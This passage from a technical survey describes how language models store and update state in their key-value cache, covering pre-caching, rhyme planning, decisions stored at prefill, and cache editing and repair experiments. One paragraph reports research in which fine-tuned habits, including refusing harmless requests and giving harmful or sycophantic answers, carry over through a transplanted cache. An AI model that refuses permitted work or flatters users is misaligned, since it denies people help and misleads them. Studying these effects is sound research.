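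Adding a bias to the attention scores, towards the current value and away from the old ones, also corrected many answers. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%, which shows that attention controls which value the model gives. The method has limited practical use because a separate program must first identify the current value, and with a fixed bias it barely helped Qwen2.5-14B.

A sentence that mentions an old value and says it no longer applies can make a model more likely to answer with that value. When Guo and colleagues moved such a sentence closer to the question without changing its wording, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old answers rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either case.

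### Newer models and longer logs

Simple overwriting is no longer hard for the strongest models, at least when the question is about a single variable. With 256 old values before the current one, GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 tests correctly. GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of the 36, even when it could reason briefly.

Guo and colleagues therefore wrote harder tests using warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations on 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right, and nine of its other responses hit the output limit before finishing. When given a summary of the final state instead of the log, both models answered all 40 correctly.

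An operation in one of these logs moves the contents of four slots in a cycle and names only the slots, not the parcels. The latest mention of a parcel therefore doesn't show where it is now, and the model has to follow the whole chain of handoffs, as in the task with the cups. These failures are a different problem from interference between old values, though Guo and colleagues present them together. The logs also don't test removals like those in the table of predicted failures, so they don't show whether 2026 models still lose the second pill.

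## Conclusions stored in the cache before they are needed

In the box task, researchers found no sign that a model computes the contents of every box before the question names one. In other tasks, results do appear in the cache early. For example, models can represent a line's rhyme at the end of the previous line, and some seem to store a decision about a customer's request while still processing the instructions.

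### Preparing for later tokens

During training, the loss at each token depends only on how well the model predicts the next one. But later predictions use the vectors of earlier tokens, so training also adjusts what the model computes at those earlier tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two effects by treating the weights as if each position had its own copy. With $\theta_i$ for the copy at token $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the loss at token $j$, the gradient is

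$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at token $i$, while the terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes there to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues call this second effect *pre-caching*. Their alternative, the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, is that the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of that happens to be useful later.

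To measure the difference, they trained some models without the $j > i$ terms. In an artificial task, each position contains a random number $x$, and the model usually has to return it. With probability $p$, it must instead return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model does much better if it computes each sine at the position where the number appears, before the sum is needed. With $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the sines are never used, but the normally trained model computed them anyway. That model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the model trained without the $j > i$ terms and 1.26 for always answering zero.

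On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in GPT-2 and somewhat more in Pythia-2.8B. A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It found that pre-cached features contributed less than others to a linear prediction of the next few tokens. But because the test covers only those few tokens, it would not detect the value of a conclusion that matters only if a question comes 500 tokens later.

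How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on artificial grammars mostly computed information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also computed a good deal about later tokens.

### A rhyme at the line break

The best-known example of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Anthropic illustrates the work with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and whose second line ends in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

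*What's the plan?* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open-weight models, using 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. For example, if the answer to a question is "elephant", a model that has already selected that word should write "an" rather than "a" before it. Adding a steering vector to the activations changed the later rhyme or answer.

That result shows that a model can respond to information about a coming rhyme, but not that it normally stores and relies on such information. *Where's the Plan?*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested this with activation patching. Linear probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families, and more clearly in larger models. But patching the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the first line's rhyme word to the line break at around layer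 30, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the transfer. The other models kept reading from the first line's rhyme word while they wrote the second line.

Information can also pass through the cache without appearing in the text. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and raised the activation of one neuron just before the answer. This changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both runs first wrote "1", and the edit had ended by then, so the difference could reach the second digit only through the stored keys and values. They selected this case because the answer changed. On another prompt, the same edit changed the probabilities, but the answer stayed 17.

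### A decision stored before the answer

Suppose a customer-service prompt states that an order is pending and that the agent may cancel only pending orders. After the prefill, the order ships. The update needing the least compute would be to recompute the keys and values of the status word and keep the rest of the cache. However, any vector after that word may depend on the old status, although the earlier vectors don't.

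Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested whether this update is enough. With $m$ for the model's preference for the new decision ("deny") over the old one ("cancel"), one can write his measure as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{fresh}} - m_{\text{stale}}},$$

where "stale" refers to the old cache and "fresh" to one computed from the new text. Refreshing only the status word gave a recovery of −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the model still decided as if the order were pending. Recomputing everything after the word as well gave 1.0. The second number follows from causal attention, because that cache is the same as a fresh one. The first is the real finding.

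Li proposes that the model works out the decision during the prefill and stores it at later tokens, such as punctuation marks. The last token then reads the stored decision instead of combining the status and the rule itself. Alternatively, the later tokens might only contain copies of the old status, which outweigh the one refreshed word. Li ran several controls to distinguish between these explanations, first on two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and then on two other model families.

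| Test | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B / Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh only the changed field | about 0 | 0.005 / 0.137 |
| Same field, inverted rule: replace only the changed word in the rule | −0.007 to 0.007 | about 0 / 0.001 |
| Same field, inverted rule: replace the tokens after that word | 0.998 to 1.009 | 1.0 / 0.995 |
| Replace the eight later positions with the largest effect | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
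| Replace eight random later positions | 0.005 to 0.035 | 0.48 / 0.53 |
| Insert the vectors of the opposite conclusion | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.98 to 1.0 |

In the inverted-rule test, the customer's account role is "verified admin" in both texts, but one tells the agent to escalate requests from verified admins and the other tells it to escalate requests from suspended users. The correct action differs although the field is identical, so copies of the field can't explain why the later vectors carry the decision.

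But they could contain only copies of the changed word in the rule, with the model still working out the conclusion at the last token. Another experiment makes this less likely. Li computed the average difference in activations between the two conclusions at a later token, using scenarios other than the one he tested, and added it to the activations in the tested scenario. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered 22% to 23% of the decision, compared with 1% for a random direction. The other scenarios used different words, so the shared direction probably represents something like "allowed" or "forbidden". The effect was weaker in Gemma-2-9B (10%) and Mistral-7B (7%), and near zero in Qwen3-8B.

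In the test that inserts the opposite conclusion, the later vectors conflict with the field, which still implies the original answer. The model's answer matches the inserted vectors. Many explanations would predict this result, because the insertion covers nearly every route from the earlier text to the answer.

In the Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, eight well-chosen positions carried most of the decision, while eight random ones carried almost none. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, eight random positions recovered about half of it. Li tested these two models on a different task, so it isn't clear whether the models or the task spread the decision across more positions.

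Li also compared how deep in the layers the decision appears at different tokens. In the first three models, a linear probe could read it at a later token 31% to 39% of the way up the layers. The last token's preference reached its final sign only at 73% to 77%, about twelve layers later. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the corresponding depths were 19% to 26% and 47% to 48%. This order is consistent with the model storing the decision first and reading it later. But Li measured the last token differently, by converting its intermediate vectors directly into word scores. This conversion could miss a decision that is already present at the last token in another form, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

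The evidence on how models read a stored conclusion is fairly consistent. In one model from each of the four families, replacing the outputs of twelve late attention heads at the last token recovered 72% to 82% of the decision, while replacing those of random heads recovered almost nothing. The way models write the conclusion is more spread out. A single sparse-autoencoder feature could perfectly separate the two conclusions, but changing it had almost no effect on the answer, and changing 30 features together recovered about half of the answer.

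### How general the result is

Li's abstract says that the field's own vectors drive less than 1% of the decision, but this is true of only some of the tests. The field alone recovered 0.137 in Mistral-7B. When the question only asked for an attribute stated in the text, the field recovered 0.25 to 0.63, since it then contains most of the answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, refreshing a changed fact in a stored user profile recovered 0.55. The profile came just before the question, so there was little text in between where the model could have stored a decision.

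Paraphrasing the text as free conversation or adding a second lookup step made little difference, and recovery from the field alone stayed between −0.012 and 0.054. But most of the mechanistic tests use templates with one field and one rule, and some cover only 12 or 18 instances per model. The paper is a preprint by a single author at the company Pine AI, and no other group appears to have directly replicated it. The closest independent support is *Contiguity, Not Importance* (Mao, Mackey and Lin, 2026), which reports that refreshing only an edited passage can leave later vectors out of date.

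### Correcting a stored decision

If later vectors contain the old decision, one can correct it without recomputing the whole prompt. Li recommends appending a line near the end that gives the new value and says it overrides the earlier one. On eight tasks with Qwen3-8B, this always produced the right decision and required the model to process about 12% of the prompt. Refreshing only the field required processing 0.6% of the prompt but never produced the right decision.

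The wording of the correction hardly mattered as long as it contained the new value. Stating the value alone worked about as well as an explicit override, while telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the safe action to 0.81. Li concludes that the old decision is a commitment that a later correction can override. That the value alone was enough also shows that tokens after the correction can still apply the rule to a new value, even with the old decision stored.

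Another method recomputes the field and only the later positions that most affect the decision. About four positions were enough for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B required more than 64. Li calls this method unreliable.

With chain of thought, however, refreshing the field alone raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 0% to 100%. The written reasoning lets the model read the field again and apply the rule to the new value. In one recorded example, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the partly refreshed cache and 249 with a fresh one, so the edit saved computation during prefill but required more during decoding.

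### Summaries that carry more than their words

If a model stores results at later tokens, the cached keys and values of a summary may contain information that its text omits. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models trained to divide their reasoning into blocks and summarise each one. After the model writes a summary, the software deletes the block from the cache but keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still read the block.

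For comparison, they discarded those keys and values after each summary and recomputed them from the prompt and the summaries alone. The text of the summary stayed the same, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The first figure is an average over 64 attempts per problem and the second over 8, but sampling error could account for only a few of the 15 percentage points.

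Kontonis and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information about the deleted blocks, but the model's unfamiliarity with the recomputed vectors could also explain it. Throughout training, the model computed every summary with its block in view, so the recomputed vectors were unlike any it had learned to use. They could hurt accuracy even if they contained everything the model needed. One could test this by training a second model on recomputed summaries and checking whether the gap closes, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

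It does test whether information survives at all. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained probes to read it from later summaries, whose wording had nothing to do with the passcode. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Probed summary | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Next summary, computed after the block was deleted | 26.7% | 23.0% |
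| Summary before the block | 10% | 10% |

The second row shows that some of the passcode moved from one summary to the next. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on the last layer found 26.5% of the digits there, but a probe on the fourth layer found only 10.8%. This difference is expected because the code must move from the block to the block's own summary and then to the next summary, and each move takes at least one layer of attention.

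So the vectors contain information that the words omit, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it. The passcode was irrelevant to the problem, and the probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. Kontonis and colleagues also trained a toy model whose accuracy rose from 77% to 95% while the amount of leaked information stayed about the same. They conclude that the leakage is a by-product of the architecture. The fall in accuracy on AIME24 is better evidence that the model uses the information, but unfamiliar vectors may have caused part of the fall.

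### Moving a cache between models

Two models with different weights can process the same text and store different vectors for it. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used this difference to find where fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on twelve tasks using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the original weights. They then generated answers with the original model using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa.

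One of these training tasks makes a model always answer in German. The original model also answered in German when it was given the same prompt and the fine-tuned model's cache. Other response conventions, such as refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred as well, and tendencies to give harmful or sycophantic answers transferred substantially. After training on bad medical advice, 7.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to other questions were harmful. The original model gave no harmful answers with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were harmful when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout the answer. Giving the fine-tuned model the original model's cache mostly removed these conventions and tendencies.

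New skills, such as extracting records in a fixed format, mostly did not transfer. The fine-tuned weights had to be active while the model wrote the answer. Loos and Eberle suggest that the cache can activate abilities the original model already has but can't add new ones.

A few positions had most of the effect, especially in the system prompt and among the markers that separate chat turns. These tokens were the same in every training example. Li also found that the tokens with the largest effect include punctuation and standard instructions, but here the cache carries a general tendency rather than a fact about the current situation. The result may also depend on the training method, since the models relied less on their cache with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

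### Stored early or gathered late

Li's results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, whose probes suggested that models collect a box's contents only after the question names the box. The two tasks differ in what a model could work out in advance.

| Task | What the text settles before the question | What experiments found stored by then |
|---|---|---|
| Account role and rule | whether the agent may carry out requests | a signal for the decision |
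| Seven boxes | seven lists of contents | links between objects and boxes, and tags on removed objects |
| Rhyming couplet | the sound of the next line's ending | the rhyme, though only one tested model relied on it |

In Li's worked example, the prompt gives the account role, then the rule, and much later the customer's request. By the end of the rule, a model can conclude that it must escalate any refund or cancellation. To prepare in the same way for the box task, the model would have to keep a list for each of the seven boxes and revise the lists after every change, although it would need only one of them in the end.

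Models store information early in both tasks, but the tasks differ in whether that information is already the answer or only the material for finding it. Li's attribute questions support this reading. They resemble the box task in that the model only has to look up a stated fact, and the field's own vectors mattered much more for these questions.

Li's experiments with reused text show that models don't always need a conclusion stored in advance. He computed the vectors for a refund policy separately, inserted them into a prompt, and then gave the order's status. The policy's vectors could not contain a decision about that order, yet the models applied the policy correctly in all 24 tests. They combined the policy with the status when they processed the status.

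The harm was greater for longer chains. In one test, a definition specified which setting governs a request, and the setting's value appeared elsewhere. When Llama-3.1-8B processed the two parts separately, its decisions agreed with those from a normal prefill 46% of the time, compared with 76% when it processed them together. For two unrelated facts, separate processing caused a loss of only 4 percentage points, although Li measured this in a different model, Mistral-7B. If a model resolves the definition early, it may need fewer layers after the question.

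The artificial task of Wu and colleagues fits this explanation. A two-layer model has too few layers to compute ten sines and add them up well at the position where the sum is needed, so it computes the sines in advance, even if most go unused. A model in the box task can find an object with a few layers of attention after the question, so it gains less from storing a complete inventory beforehand.

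However, it is still unclear when the model stores the decisions Li describes. In his example, the positions with the largest effect include the punctuation at the end of the rule, but also words in the final instruction. Those words come before the last token but after the customer's request, so a model that gathers everything at question time could also store a decision there. Replacing only the vectors between the rule and the request would distinguish this from earlier storage. For the boxes, the equivalent experiment would look for the inventory in the middle layers at earlier tokens, which Tang and colleagues did not do.

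## Changing a fact that is already in the cache

An AI agent's software often edits the middle of the agent's context, for example by replacing an outdated search result or deleting an abandoned plan, while keeping the thousands of tokens that follow. Recomputing the keys and values for those tokens is slow, so engineers try to reuse the cached ones. Experiments with this reuse also reveal how models hold state, because they create mismatches between the text and the cache that don't occur in ordinary generation.

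### Four ways to change a fact

Mao and colleagues built their test texts around short records such as "X uses alias A. A has value 4471. B has value 8730." The model has to give the value of X's alias, which is 4471. If X's alias changes to B, the correct answer becomes 8730, but the last two sentences, which act as a lookup table, stay the same. The model processed those sentences when X's alias was still A, so their vectors may already link X to 4471.

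| Operation | In the example | Lookup table's vectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Append a correction | Add "X now uses alias B" at the end | Based on A, which the text still contains |
| Hide old positions | Block all further attention to "A" | Stale |
| Edit cached vectors | Overwrite the key and value of "A" | Stale |
| Recompute from changed text | Write "B" for "A" and process the text again from there | Based on B |

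Appending the new fact leaves no stale cache entries, because a fresh prefill of the longer text would produce the same cache. Full recomputation also leaves none, but it takes the most compute. Recomputing only some of the later tokens takes less, but the rest stay stale.

If an edit changes the length of the text, later tokens also move to new positions. The software can correct the position encoded in their keys exactly by undoing the old rotation and applying the new one, but this doesn't update the content of the keys or values. *PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that content changes when a passage in the middle of a long prompt is edited, by comparing the old value vectors with correct ones in three models. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.68 to 0.75 for tokens just after the edited passage and 0.97 to 0.99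 at the far end of the text.

Small changes far from the edit can matter. When Yang and colleagues recomputed only the region near the edit, the models continued the text exactly as they would with a clean cache in 81% to 87% of cases. Also recomputing a few distant blocks that received a lot of attention raised this to 95% to 97%, while recomputing the same number of random blocks instead gave 81% to 89%.

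### Recomputing a window after the edit

Mao and colleagues placed their records in about 5,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The old and new aliases had the same number of tokens, so no token changed position. Every method recomputed the edited words plus 32 later positions, and the methods differed only in how they chose those 32.

The table shows how far each method restored the preference for the new answer over the old one. As in Li's measure, 0 is the stale cache's score and 1 is a clean cache's.

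| Choice of the 32 positions | Llama | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the edit | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Most attention from the question | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Largest change in keys and values at an early layer | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Delimiters nearest the edit | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These scores are for two-step questions, which require both the alias and the lookup table. On direct questions about the edited fact, every method scored at least 0.98.

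The random row is the most informative about how the models work. The question's tokens could attend to the new alias B and both lines of the table, which was enough to work out 8730, but the models still preferred 4471. They must have relied on links formed while processing the table, which agrees with Li's finding that refreshing only the changed field leaves the old decision in place.

The window's success is less surprising, because its 32 positions usually covered the whole lookup table. The text from the edit to the end of the record had a median length of 24 tokens in Llama and 28 in Qwen3. A window of 8 positions scored 0.11 or less. When Mao and colleagues moved the table 250 tokens further down, the 32-token window no longer reached it, and its score fell to between 0.01 and 0.09.

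Finding the table is only part of the problem, because a window placed at its true location scored 0.90 in Qwen3 but only 0.64 in Mistral and 0.43 in Llama. The Llama results also cover only the easier questions, because the researchers excluded any question that a model got wrong with a clean cache, and Llama got about two thirds wrong at this distance.

### Copied and recomputed vectors

To find the most influential positions, Mao and colleagues copied vectors from a clean cache into the stale one. Copying the top eight positions recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the preference. Recomputing the same eight positions inside the stale cache recovered 0.21 in Llama and about 0.01 in the other two models.

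Suppose one of those positions is the full stop after "8730". In the clean run, it attends to table tokens that have already attended to "alias B", so its vector can already link X to 8730. Copying the vector brings that link into the stale cache. If the model recomputes the full stop there instead, the full stop can attend to the new alias, but it also attends to table tokens that still link X to 4471. It then mostly reproduces the old link.

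A window that starts directly after the edit avoids this problem. Its first token attends only to the unchanged text before the edit and the new alias. Each later token also attends to the recomputed tokens before it, so every vector in the window is the same as in a clean prefill, up to rounding. Copying and recomputing should therefore give the same result, and in Mao and colleagues' tests their scores differed by less than 0.02.

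Li proposed that models store conclusions at delimiters, such as punctuation marks, yet recomputing the delimiters scored at most 0.13. The score would be low even if delimiters did hold the conclusion, because recomputed delimiters still attend to neighbouring tokens whose cache entries are stale. The result shows that refreshing delimiters is a poor repair method, but it is weak evidence about where models store conclusions.

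Copying clean vectors is a better test of storage. In Mao and colleagues' development examples, most of the effect of copying came from content words that the delimiter method left out, so delimiters are probably not the main store in this task. This is compatible with Li's results. Li's evidence that a few positions are decisive came from copying, which may explain why recomputing such positions was an unreliable repair.

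A recomputed region doesn't always have to begin at the edit. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, used texts in which two facts share a key, such as two values for the same name. They deleted one fact, which changes the list of values the model should give, and recomputed 2% of the tokens after it. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B then gave the right list with each of three methods, which all used the same scores for each token's relevance to the question.

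| What the researchers recomputed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The highest-scoring individual tokens | 7.3% |
| The single best continuous window | 75.0% |
| Several high-scoring passages | 89.6% |

Recomputing several passages gave 90% to 100% correct answers in five models of up to 235 billion parameters. The recomputed tokens still attended to stale tokens between the passages, so correct answers don't always require recomputing everything after the edit. Stale tokens may do less harm in this task than in the lookup table because the remaining fact states its value directly, and the model doesn't have to follow a link from the edited words to another passage.

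### Cancelling the influence of stale vectors

A cached passage can affect new tokens in two ways. New tokens can attend to the passage's own keys and values, or to those of tokens after it that have already attended to it. Deleting the passage's keys and values stops only the direct influence.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, leave the later vectors stale and compensate for them. They train a small set of extra weights that write new keys and values into the deleted passage's positions. The training objective is that the model should continue as if it had never read the passage. Attention adds up contributions from all positions, so the new vectors can supply the difference between what the later tokens contribute and what they should contribute. In one attention layer, the desired effect on a new token is

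$$\sum_{j \in \text{deleted}} \hat w_j \hat v_j \;\approx \sum_{j \in \text{later}} \left(\tilde w_j \tilde v_j - w_j v_j\right).$$

Here $w_j$ and $v_j$ are the attention weights and values with the old cache, $\tilde w_j$ and $\tilde v_j$ are those with a clean cache, and $\hat w_j$ and $\hat v_j$ are those for the learned vectors. The researchers use this equation for intuition and don't train on it directly.

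On Yu and colleagues' main test, with texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, their method nearly matched full recomputation. Simply removing the passage's vectors and keeping the rest could fail completely. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a cache no longer contains the deleted information. Yu and colleagues give this warning about their own method and advise against relying on it to remove confidential data.

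### Hiding a record that is still needed

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model can no longer attend to an outdated record. In one test, the text gives a duration of 12 hours, then changes the number to 18 and says to use the earlier unit. The correct answer is "18 hours", so the model still needs the unit from the old record.

Hiding the whole record increased the preference for the new answer over the old one in all eight models tested, but six of them gave fewer complete answers. Qwen3 models left out the unit or wrote only "units", and Llama-3.2-3B sometimes gave the wrong unit. In 103 of their 120 answers, the two Gemma models gave the correct quantity but then kept writing until they reached the token limit. When only the number 12 was hidden, all eight models answered all 60 questions completely.

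The preference measure did not detect these failures. In all 198 answers that hiding the record spoiled, the model still preferred the new answer to the old one. In seven of the eight models, the average probability of the new answer fell, but that of the old answer fell further. So it matters that Mao and colleagues also checked the generated text. With the window after the edit, 95% to 100% of the answers changed to the new value.

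In texts about moving objects, an outdated location can still be necessary. Suppose Ann carries an apple into the kitchen, drops it and walks to the garden. Her move to the kitchen no longer gives her own location, but it determines where the apple is. Zhou and colleagues tested this with events scattered through about 32,000 tokens of book text and 100 questions about where objects had been. Qwen3-32B answered 40 correctly with the full cache, 15 when they hid all but each person's latest move, and 39 when they also kept the moves that determine where objects are.

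### What later vectors keep of an old record

In the duration example, the answer depended on a detail in the hidden record itself. Zhou and colleagues also tested how much information about an old record remains in the vectors of later tokens. They adapted 600 cases from MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several facts. In one case, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later update names Stanton as the creator. When asked who employs the creator, the model should now answer Pixar, or Dark Horse Comics if the question is about the time before the update.

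Deleting the old creator record and recomputing the rest improved answers about the present but lowered accuracy on questions about the past by 20 to 41 percentage points compared with only hiding the record. Deletion gives the later tokens new vectors computed without the record and also moves them to earlier positions. To separate these effects, the researchers started with the record hidden and made only one change at a time.

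| Model | Question about | Record only hidden | Later tokens moved, content kept | Later vectors recomputed, positions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Present | 86.3% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Past | 74.0% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Present | 66.3% | 66.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Past | 80.2% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Present | 84.2% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Past | 82.3% | 82.2% | 44.8% |

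Moving the tokens made almost no difference, so the loss comes from recomputing their vectors. While processing the sentences about employers, the model could still read that Mignola was the creator, and some of that information remained in those sentences' vectors. This information helps with a question about the past because it leads to Dark Horse Comics, but it competes with the update when the question is about the present. Recomputation clearly improved answers about the present in both Qwen3 models, but the gain was uncertain in Llama.

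The old facts in these texts are true, so a model could also remember them from training, which probably explains part of the accuracy that remained after recomputation. But on questions the models got wrong without any text, hiding the record still gave better results than recomputation, so the later vectors must have supplied some of the information.

Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, found a similar effect with simpler texts. Each text came in two versions, one saying that register S is online and the other that it is offline. A later sentence in both said only that register M mirrors S. They removed the first sentence's vectors from the cache and asked Qwen3-8B for the state of M. The answer differed between the two versions in 131 of 256 pairs, and in 130 of those it matched the state given in the removed sentence.

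The model's ability to use the stored state depended on the wording. Qwen3-8B gave the right state 94% of the time when the second sentence said that an alert flag "was made consistent with" a check result, but 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it said the flag "was written from" the result. Yet a linear probe could read the state from the second sentence's vectors at least 99% of the time for each of the 16 wordings that Cai and Cai tried.

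The model could also recover very little content this way. It got 93% of two-way states right, but did no better than chance with four options and never recovered a three-digit number. Stale vectors did lead models to answer 4471 in Mao and colleagues' experiments, but that number was still in the lookup table, so the models only needed a link that selected it. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since almost all the net loss on questions about the past came from the 520 cases in which the old answer still appeared elsewhere in the text. Later vectors may mainly store choices between items that are still in the text.

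Some designs avoid such links between passages. In *Memory as a Cache*, Wang and Liu (2026) built models of up to 1.5 billion parameters that encode each block of text separately. Removing a block leaves the memory exactly as it would have been without that block. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than in a transformer of the same size with the same position encoding. A transformer with rotary positions did 7% to 9% better than their basic design. Encoding blocks separately made prediction harder mainly where the evidence for a token was in an earlier block, although the layers that read the stored blocks could make up for this.

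### When nobody edits the cache

In ordinary generation, text is only added at the end, so the cache always matches the text. The model never encounters a new alias followed by a lookup table that it processed with the old alias. Its answer in that artificial situation shows which vectors it relies on, but doesn't mean it would make the same mistake when reading an ordinary correction.

However, the links in later vectors also form in ordinary text, and they remain after an update. Zhou and colleagues' experiments roughly measure the harm these links cause, because the unmodified cache in their tests is what a model has in ordinary generation. The table shows accuracy on 1,800 questions about the present, three for each of the 600 cases.

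| Model | Unmodified cache | Old records hidden | Old records deleted, the rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 83.2% | 92.8% |

Most of the improvement came from hiding the old records in Llama-3.2-3B and from recomputing the later vectors in Qwen3-32B. An outdated fact can therefore lower accuracy even when the model no longer attends to the sentence that stated it. Guo, Fang and colleagues' account of interference, in which attention goes to old values instead of the current one, covers only the direct influence of the old records.

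The effect also depends on how often a model gives outdated answers. In histories of about 39,000 to 80,000 tokens, hiding old records raised Gemma 4 26B-A4B's share of complete answers from 29.5% to 49.6%, mostly by correcting answers that had used an old fact. Qwen3.8-27B rarely made that mistake, and its share fell from 90.1% to 80.4%, largely because it kept checking records until it reached the token limit. Deleting the old records and recomputing the rest gave the best results for both models.

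An explicit correction in the text is often enough in simple cases. When Cai and Cai included a later update to a register's state, the model followed it in all 96 tests, even though the earlier vectors still held the old state. Realistic text also tends to repeat important facts. In 247 recorded agent runs with Qwen3-8B, Cai and Cai removed the vectors of the tool output in which the answer first appeared. The model still favoured the correct answer in 242 of them, and in 232 the answer also appeared elsewhere as text. The links in later vectors probably matter most when the model must combine several facts to reach an answer that the text never states.

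## Losing access to stored state in long or compressed contexts

As a text grows, a fact stated earlier can stop influencing the model's answers because attention gives its key and value too little weight, even though both remain unchanged in the cache. The software that serves the model may also delete or shrink old entries to save memory. The two problems look alike from the outside because in both cases the answer ignores something the text stated.

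### How attention spreads out

Suppose one cached token holds the current location of a key, and its attention score is 10 higher than that of each of $n$ other tokens. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n} = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-10}}.$$

The right token's share of the attention is about 0.96 for $n$ = 1,000, 0.69 for 10,000 and 0.18 for 100,000. Each irrelevant token gets 1/22,000 of the right token's weight, but at $n$ = 100,000 they together take most of the attention. Researchers call this dilution. Interference from old values follows the same formula, but in that case a few competing tokens with high scores draw attention away from the right one.

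Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, give a general upper bound on the attention weight of the right token. If at least $m$ other tokens score no more than $\Delta$ below it, its weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$. In the worst case, where all competitors trail by the same amount, a weight of 0.9 requires a lead of 9.1 among 1,000 tokens and 13.7 among 100,000. The lead has to grow by 2.3 each time the text becomes ten times longer.

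A value can still be readable when its attention weight is small. The head outputs $w$ times the right value plus a weighted sum of the others. If the others point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. For $n$ = 100,000, their weighted sum is about 0.003 times the length of a single value, compared with 0.18 for the right value's contribution, so later layers could still pick out the location. Several heads reading the same token can also help if their remaining attention falls on different tokens. But real value vectors are not independent, and any component they share adds up instead of cancelling.

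Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention in a standard transformer must eventually become diluted as the text gets longer. If all attention scores lie within a range of width $\delta$, no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With a finite vocabulary, $\delta$ stays below a fixed limit however long the text is, because attention only averages vectors and the other layers are continuous functions.

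How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average $\delta$ of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8. At 5.7, no token out of 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the attention, while at 14.8 one token out of a million could get 72%. In Gemma 7B the maximum was 32.7, which sets no practical limit. The theorem therefore allows a few very selective heads at any length in use today, although $\delta$ is only an upper limit on how well a head separates close competitors.

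### Making attention sharper

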